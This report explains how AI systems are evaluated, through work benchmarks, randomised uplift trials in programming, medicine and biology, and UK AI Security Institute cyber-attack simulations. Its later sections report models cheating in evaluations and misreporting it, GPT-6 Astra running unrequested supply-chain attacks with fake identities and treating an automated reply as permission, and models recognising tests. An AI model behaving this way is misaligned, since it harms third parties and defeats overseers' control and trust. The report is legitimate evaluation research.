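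Other tests leave such tasks out. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Claude Fable 5.2's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a substitute model was used. If a model scored 60% on 113 tasks, counting the other nine as failures would lower its score to 55.6%.

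The choice of tasks also has a large effect. Language models helped make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and nobody knows how far this moved them from ordinary work. RLI included only projects that could be judged by eye or ear, which favoured multimedia. GDPval covers a wider range of occupations, but experts wrote its tasks for a test and may have left out the confusion of a real assignment.

### Finished jobs and partial credit

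OSWorld 2.0 tests how well an agent operates a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gives 72.9% for Anthropic's model. To interpret these scores, a reader has to know whether they are the share of tasks the agent finished or an average that includes partial credit.

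On a test with 100 tasks of ten steps each, an agent that completes 73 tasks and achieves nothing on the rest would score 73% with or without partial credit. An agent that gets seven or eight steps right on every task, but never all ten, could also score 73% with partial credit, but it would score zero if only completed tasks counted. Nobody can convert one kind of score into the other without the results for each task, so comparing OSWorld's 72.6% with the RLI's 15.8% doesn't show that operating a computer is the easier skill.

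AA-Briefcase, from the ranking company Artificial Analysis, consists of 91 tasks from projects that would last several weeks, with information scattered across emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. The stronger models satisfied the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

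If a task has n requirements and a model meets each with probability q, independently of the others, then

chance of full completion = qⁿ

With 20 requirements and q = 0.9, the model earns 90% in partial credit but completes only 12% of tasks. If q rises to 0.95, it completes 36%. Real requirements are not independent, but the calculation shows why all-or-nothing scores can stay low for a long time and then climb quickly, even when models improve gradually.

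### What the tests leave out

All three tests give the agent its instructions once and judge what it hands in, whereas real clients often discover what they want by looking at a draft. The agent also never has to persuade a colleague to send a missing figure. The RLI excludes projects that involve direct contact with the client, such as tutoring and customer service. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* observes that in GDPval's first results, models seemed weaker in occupations where people build relationships over time or have to infer what is left unsaid. Brand and Burnham add that agents don't have to consider a company's policies or strategy.

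The scores are a poor measure of the consequences of mistakes. In a preference test, a wrong dosage in a care plan can count the same as an ugly table, since either can lose one comparison. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, is stricter. A submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on its main measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 on this test. Both models can therefore complete some legal assignments, although earlier models scored zero in law on GDPx.

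Checking takes time, and none of the headline scores includes it. Suppose a job takes a professional H hours. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes C hours, and the result is usable with probability p. If it isn't, the professional starts again. Then

expected hours saved = pH − C

For a 29-hour project and Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, the first term is 4.6 hours, so three hours of checking would leave a small saving and five would produce a loss. If every attempt also used the full $150 agent budget, each success would cost about $950 on average, compared with the freelancers' average price of about $600. Actual spending was lower because the testers set the limit so that most projects would not reach it. The RLI's measure of cost savings counts a failed project as a saving of zero, although the client would have paid for the attempt.

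Errors that look like good work take the most effort to find. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own organisation's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. While running a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Jones cites a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University. In it, 40% said they had received poor AI-generated work in the past month, which they or a colleague then had to redo.

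### What a low score shows about usefulness

A score of 15.8% on the RLI is good evidence that a client could not hand over a random freelance project and expect to use the result. The agent may still be useful for the other 84% of projects. For example, a designer could keep a rejected floor plan and correct two walls. Trials with human participants would be needed to measure how much people gain from working with AI in this way. The score is also an average across kinds of work on which agents perform differently. Even the early agents, with success rates below 3%, produced some acceptable sound effects, logos and reports, so the average is of little use to a client who needs only logos.

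In the Epoch AI study, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Hong and colleagues would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models in a later round met the standard for employees either. But Epoch AI had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first try. Removing it made the test harder, and the score no longer reflects a job that Epoch AI's staff now partly leave to the model.

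## Randomised trials: programmers, patients and laboratory novices

Uplift is the difference between people's results with an AI system and their results without it. A test of the model alone cannot measure uplift, because it measures neither of these results. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of a set of tax questions correctly. Its users may still gain nothing if they would have got 90% right with a search engine, if they describe their circumstances badly, or if they ignore the advice. But a chatbot that is right only half the time could be very useful to an accountant who can quickly spot the wrong answers.

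Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't is also unreliable. Programmers who pay for an AI assistant may be more ambitious or have easier work than those who don't, and either could explain a difference in output. In a randomised trial, the researchers use chance to decide who may use the system. Each person has two possible results, one with AI and one without, and nobody can observe both. But if chance alone decided who got access, the group without AI shows roughly what the other group would have achieved without it, so

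uplift = average result with access − average result without access

Many trials report a ratio instead of a difference. Either way, the confidence interval allows for one group having been luckier or more skilled than the other. The trials compare having access with not having it, so somebody in the AI group who never opened the chatbot stays in that group. If researchers removed such people, the groups would no longer differ only by chance.

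### Programmers who were slower than they thought

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who work on large open-source projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the average project had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

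The trial measured how long each task took, including any changes that reviewers asked for. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests, and found gains of 14% to 51%. AI can raise these counts without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing. METR's developers had fixed their list of tasks before the coin flips, which limits this problem. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on tasks where AI was allowed, so counting lines would have shown a large gain.

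The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but chance had given the AI group slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The researchers corrected for this with a regression on the logarithm of the time, which in simplified form is

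log(time) = a + b × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + c × log(forecast time)

The percentage change due to AI is then e^b − 1, and a slowdown of 19% corresponds to b = 0.174.

Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had needed 80 minutes, while the trial's estimate was 119. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%. The confidence interval for the slowdown only just excludes zero, so its exact size is uncertain, but the trial is still strong evidence against the saving that the developers believed in.

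Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they generally knew which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for taking less time.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that it could add little. The projects were large and complicated. The AI lacked regular contributors' knowledge of unwritten conventions, and its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting,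 checking the AI's work and doing nothing.

The recordings also help rule out simpler explanations. Developers used AI in 84% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, and rarely used it where it was not. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but they were slowed about as much as the others, who showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. However, the study had only 16 developers, who reported their own times and knew whether they could use AI. The researchers warn that AI might speed up people who are starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code. The study also tested tools from early 2025, and Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable models could reverse the result.

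### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed the result. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) published the estimates in February. A negative number means tasks took less time when AI was allowed.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
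|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone rules out the possibility that AI made no difference. The estimate for the returning developers moved by 37 points, which suggests that the tools had become more useful to them. But METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

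Some developers refused to take part because random assignment would have made them do about half of their tasks without AI. Others took part but held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had done this. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours each with or without AI. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the 20-hour task, the trial will show no saving.

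Developers could also bias the result after tasks were randomly assigned. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the average time without AI would look shorter than it should. Time had also become harder to measure, because when an agent works for an hour while its user does something else, the user has to decide how much of that hour to count.

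Most of these problems make AI look less useful than it is, so METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speed-up. METR says the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been affected, but the missing developers may be the heaviest users of AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. The second trial therefore differs from the first in its tools, pay and selection of tasks, and nobody can say how much of the 37-point change is due to the tools.

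METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration". This is more confident than the February analysis, which described the data as only very weak evidence for the size of any speedup. METR's belief that developers now gain more from AI rests partly on conversations with them.

METR is considering several other designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding any back, but would make the work less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also remove the choice of tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR also plans to study questionnaires and records of ordinary work.

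### How far people can judge their own gains

A questionnaire avoids these difficulties because nobody has to give up AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. That would mean a time saving of 67%, far beyond what either of METR's trials measured.

Part of the difference may come from what the question measures. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days has worked much faster, but might not have built it at all without AI. METR therefore also asked, in three different ways, how much more valuable people's work had become. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For March 2025, when METR's first trial was running, the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times. The respondents were mostly not the people in the trial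 and did different work, so their answers do not directly contradict its result.

Still, there are reasons to distrust them. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions. It could see the published work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic. METR advises AI companies that survey their staff about productivity, as Anthropic does, to ask about value, and preferably to question managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

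### Patients and chatbots

The participants in the programming trial had more expertise in their work than the AI. Members of the public who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have less medical knowledge to draw on than the chatbot, so they might be expected to gain more from using one. A team led from the University of Oxford tested this in a trial published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes it as the largest study of how well language models help the public make medical decisions.

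Doctors helped to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Each described a person's symptoms, medical history and lifestyle, and a panel of doctors decided the right answers in advance. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain and asked them what might be wrong with the person and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or treating the problem at home. Some used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was Google, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*.

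Newsmax's *Study* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, gives the main figures.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | No worse than people with a model | No worse than people with a model |

The 60-point gap in identifying conditions is too large to be due to chance. Even if only 300 people had used a model, a result of 34.5% would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The gap in choosing the right action is much smaller, about 12 points, partly because the models themselves were not very good at it. A model that names the right illness may still give poor advice on how urgent it is, so the 94.9% score for identifying conditions would have been a misleading guide to a chatbot's usefulness even if every user had understood the chatbot perfectly.

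The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely to see what went wrong. People often left out symptoms or described them inaccurately. Two participants with the same scenario, bleeding on the brain, both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot correctly advised the one who reported the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, but recommended that the other, who wrote of a "terrible" headache, lie down in a dark room. The second participant had supplied nearly all the important facts, and the model gave worse advice because of a small difference in wording. Models also gave false information in some conversations. CNA reports that user error seemed to account for about half of the mistakes.

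Good advice could still go to waste. eNCA's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*, a report from the news agency AFP, notes that some participants had trouble choosing between the possibilities a chatbot offered, while others misunderstood its advice or ignored it. A simple calculation shows how much these steps matter. If people can succeed only by describing the case well enough, getting a correct answer and then accepting it,

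success rate = P(good description) × P(correct answer) × P(acceptance)

If the middle term is 0.949 and the result is 0.345, the other two terms multiply to 0.36, or about 0.6 each if they are equal. A model that never made a mistake would raise the success rate only from 34.5% to 36%. This calculation simplifies real conversations, since people sometimes guess the illness without help, and a better model might also ask about symptoms they had left out. But better medical knowledge alone would have helped these participants very little.

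Developers often test with a second language model playing the patient, which costs far less than recruiting 1,298 people. The Oxford team also tried this and concluded that simulated patients did not predict how real people would fare. Real participants often left out relevant details, whereas a simulated patient tends to report its symptoms fully and clearly. The finding is also a reason for caution about τ-bench, the customer-service test in the Princeton study, because it relies on a simulated customer.

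The participants were not ill, however. Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, told CNA that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up case. Someone with a real headache knows how bad it is, and may be more careful with the answer because it matters. OpenAI objected that it had withdrawn the model used in the trial and that ChatGPT's current models are significantly better at health questions. That claim of improvement was based on internal data, and the trial showed that better answers in a test don't always reach the user.

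### Novices in a laboratory

AI developers and governments worry that chatbots could help untrained people acquire dangerous biological skills. Leading models already do better than experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, but those tests do not show whether a beginner could do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to test this.

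The research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. All received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks, with as many attempts as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

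The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The success rate was a fifth lower with AI, but so few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

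Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected, and only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. Doubling the odds of success would have raised that rate to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Even if the odds had tripled, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance of detecting the effect was 73%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

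The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. The model accounts for differences in people's skill and in the difficulty of the tasks. It lets AI's effect vary between tasks but assumes that the effects are related, so tasks with many successes provide some information about those with few. It estimates that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, which would raise a rate of 20% to about 28%. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which means that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the model gives an 85.5% probability of some benefit. Under the model, a very large benefit is unlikely for these participants and AI models.

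The AI group did better on parts of the work. On the core task that most people completed, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Its members also finished that task about six days earlier. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are not independent, because a group that gets ahead at an early step tends to stay ahead at later ones. Still, they suggest that counting only finished sequences hid a real but modest advantage.

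The participants' behaviour helps to explain why the advantage was not larger. The models could give beginners useful step-by-step instructions, but they often made mistakes where a task depended on exact details, and people without training are less likely to notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show manual techniques. Participants who used the models more did no better on the task the researchers examined. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group, unlike METR's programmers, came to think the models helped less, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

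Hong and colleagues say that their results should not be used as a worst-case estimate, because trained users, specialised tools or newer models might produce a larger effect. The trial also provided the equipment and materials and simplified some of the work, so completing its tasks would not show that someone could carry out a whole project alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial. The researchers consulted it about the design, over which it had no authority, and it had a representative on the advisory board.

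### Slow trials and fast models

All three trials used AI systems that their developers had replaced or improved by the autumn of 2026. The laboratory trial finished in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. Trials also take a lot of time and money. METR's first one took about 490 hours of developers' time, or roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour, before any other costs. The laboratory participants spent about 22,600 hours in their sessions. By contrast, an AI developer can compare a new model with an old one on a benchmark by running the same questions again. METR expects trials to become even more expensive as working without AI becomes slower relative to working with it.

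A developer cannot learn from the Oxford trial whether this month's model helps patients, and can learn it from a benchmark score only by assuming that patients will describe their symptoms properly and act on good advice. The three trials tested assumptions like these, which were wrong often enough that nobody should take them for granted with a new model. A trial's estimate of uplift goes out of date quickly, but its evidence about how people leave out symptoms, overlook errors or misjudge their own speed probably lasts longer, because those habits depend on people as well as on the model. The Oxford researchers plan to repeat their study over time and in other countries and languages, which would show how much of the problem better models have removed.

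Records of ordinary work can provide evidence faster than randomised trials and cover far more people. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It compared developers who had started using an AI tool with similar developers in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Unlike participants in a randomised trial, these developers chose when to adopt AI, perhaps just as they were beginning a busy period. To reduce that problem, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and checked that adopting non-AI tools did not produce the same pattern.

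The effect was much larger on early stages of the work than on its final product. For developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases (finished versions published for others to use) by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still have to do between writing code and publishing it, such as reviewing changes and deciding what belongs in a release.

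Their model shows how strong such a bottleneck can be. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the next stage depends on the earlier one, and σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. Suppose θ is 0.5, so a 1% increase in code initially brings 0.5% more output at the next stage. Then 2.8 times as much code produces only 1.24 times as much output, and unlimited code would produce 1.26 times as much. Under these assumptions, speeding up human review would increase output more than generating code even faster.

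Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share of the new apps attracted hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover the good ones, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which can save a great deal of work.

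## Safety tests: the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks

The biology trial tested whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Because agents can act alone, testers also need to find out whether a model could do something dangerous by itself, and whether it would do so without being asked. A model may have the ability to cause harm but no tendency to do so unprompted.

Measuring a model's capability and studying its conduct require nearly opposite tests. To measure capability, testers tell the model to carry out an attack and switch off the filters that would normally block the attack, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. To study conduct, they give the model a legitimate task with limits and watch whether it stays within them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has run both kinds of test on computer security.

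### The Last Ones

AISI's first tests, in 2023, were questions in a chat window. It then moved to puzzles in which a model exploits a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden string of characters. Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine many steps on many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from the first look around to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. A model can use up to 100 million tokens per run, nearly four times the average for an attempt at SWE-Marathon. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, which let testers record how far a failed run got.

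AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the test, in 3 of 10 runs. But the network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software. The model also started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but that the test could not show how it would do against a well-defended one.

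AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10 runs. The success rate had apparently doubled within weeks.

### Do six successes in ten beat three?

The usual formula for the standard error works badly with so few runs. It would give 30% plus or minus 28 points for the first version, and for a model that succeeded every time it would give a margin of zero. The Wilson interval is better. It contains every true success rate p that lies close enough to the observed rate p̂, with the standard error calculated from p:

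|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With n = 10, this gives about 11% to 60% for three successes and 31% to 83% for six. Any true rate between 31% and 60% is compatible with both results, so the newer version may be no better than the older one.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference either, so it helps to compare the two results directly. If the versions were equally good and chance alone decided which of the 20 runs contained the nine successes, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about 37% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A difference of one run can also be mistaken for a meaningful change. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave that model 2 successes in 10, and AISI's later post gave it 3.

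Counting completed steps also captures progress in failed runs. The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But as in the biology trial, the steps are not independent of one another, and they differ in difficulty, so six more steps may represent a large advance or a small one.

Like the six successes, AISI's other tests suggest that models have improved. Its second simulated network, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it and got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, but the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 runs. On AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, the first version succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also has six puzzles that it expects to take experts at least eight hours. Mythos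 Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can no longer use them to tell the best models apart. The evidence that models improved greatly within a year or so is strong, but the evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better than the first is much weaker.

### A network without a planted weakness

AISI warned in its first report on Mythos Preview that undefended networks would soon be too easy a test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, it spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity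 simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, after an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Sol here. The Wilson interval for 11 successes in 11 attempts starts at 74%, and a model with that success rate would fail five attempts in a row only about once in 840 sets of five.

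It is less clear what the success means for real companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. An error in the network's router let the models start closer to the protected systems than AISI intended. Nobody was watching for intruders, one Windows security feature was off, and the network had no cloud services or real users. The "five hours" Engadget reported was the time of the fastest of the 12 runs, while the median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on computer security, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

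AISI says that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance might improve the models' results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives evidence of the models' limits from tests on real software and hardware without planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any at the top level.

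### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI told the models to attack in all these tests, but it limited what they could attack. In July 2026 it reported how often the models broke those limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the model does something out of scope or against the rules to reach its goal, such as searching the web for the solution or attacking the testing software. A second model read the records of the runs and flagged such attempts. Every model checked had tried to cheat in at least some runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. These are minimum figures because the second model may have missed cases. METR had the same problem when it tested Sol.

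More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, so AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal. When asked afterwards, the models did not always admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

In September, AISI published a test to study such conduct. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a security task in a simulation before the model's public release, with the filters against cyberattacks switched off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model also received a summary of earlier failed attempts. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (corrupting software that other people rely on) against a simulated target outside the scope of its task. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply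 chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers and used false accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Because the reply could be read as an invitation, AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. That result is more worrying than the 29.2%, because the new instructions left much less room for misunderstanding.

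The percentages would fit 14 successes for Astra and 3 for Sol in 48 runs each. The confidence intervals would then be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. The difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two newer models in the opposite order. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the launch, calls Astra better aligned than Sol.

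| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted shortcut during very hard security tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or barrier at work | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in workplace software | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both sets of results may be right. AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, and Astra is far more skilled. Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Astra also did more of the activity that leads up to an attack. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on the planted shortcuts, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This training may have carried over to shortcuts in a test but not to strangers' software. Neither set of results can therefore settle the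 broad claim that Astra is "better aligned". *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security vendor Socket, points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card describes them.

### From a test result to a product

Nobody should read 29.2% as the chance that Astra will attack someone during an ordinary task. For a product, the rate depends on at least two more numbers:

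rate in use = P(situation like the test) × P(attack in that situation) × P(safeguards miss it)

AISI estimated only the middle term. Suppose one task in 10,000 puts the model in such a situation and the safeguards miss one attack in 100. In ten million tasks, about three attacks would then get past the safeguards. If the safeguards missed half of the attacks, about 150 would get through. The test shows that Astra's training did not reliably prevent such attacks, so a user's protection depends heavily on the safeguards. People who run the model without them, such as the developer's own researchers, don't have that protection.

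Instructions can also change the middle term. OpenAI normally gives its agents a policy on when they must stop and ask the user for approval. In the tests with workplace software, this policy reduced Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

### How little a clean record proves

Astra's score of zero on the planted shortcuts looks reassuring, but OpenAI itself warns that it does not establish that the model would respect every limit elsewhere. Part of the reason is statistical. If a model causes harm in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can find the largest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

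(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a product that handles a million tasks a day could fail on 10,000 of them, if the tasks resembled those in the test. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $5 million.

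The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If testers run ten scenarios 30 times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 300 runs provide only as much information as ten. The true share of scenarios that lead to harm could then be as high as 26%. New scenarios are therefore more useful than repeats, as they were in the LeetCode study, unless the testers already know which scenario concerns them.

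### Models that recognise a test

Even 30,000 clean runs would be weak evidence of safety if the model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. Researchers call such detection "evaluation awareness". Suppose a model detects the test in 90% of runs and always behaves well when it does. Only 30 of 300 clean runs would then be evidence of how it behaves in real use, where its rate of harm could be nearly 10%. If the tests instead measured a harm rate of 1%, the rate in real use would be 10%.

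Models were already fairly good at recognising tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records of tests and of real use and asked them to tell which was which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 for discrimination, the measure from the Princeton study on which 0.5 is chance. People scored 0.92. Both models and people recognised tests more easily in records of agents at work than in chats.

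Agents can also look for clues. In April 2026, AISI reported on an agent it had put in a "sandbox", a sealed-off computing environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

A model that recognises a test may attack its targets more readily because it believes they are imaginary, and the test then overstates the danger. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September results, but thinks Astra might attempt the same attacks outside a simulation.

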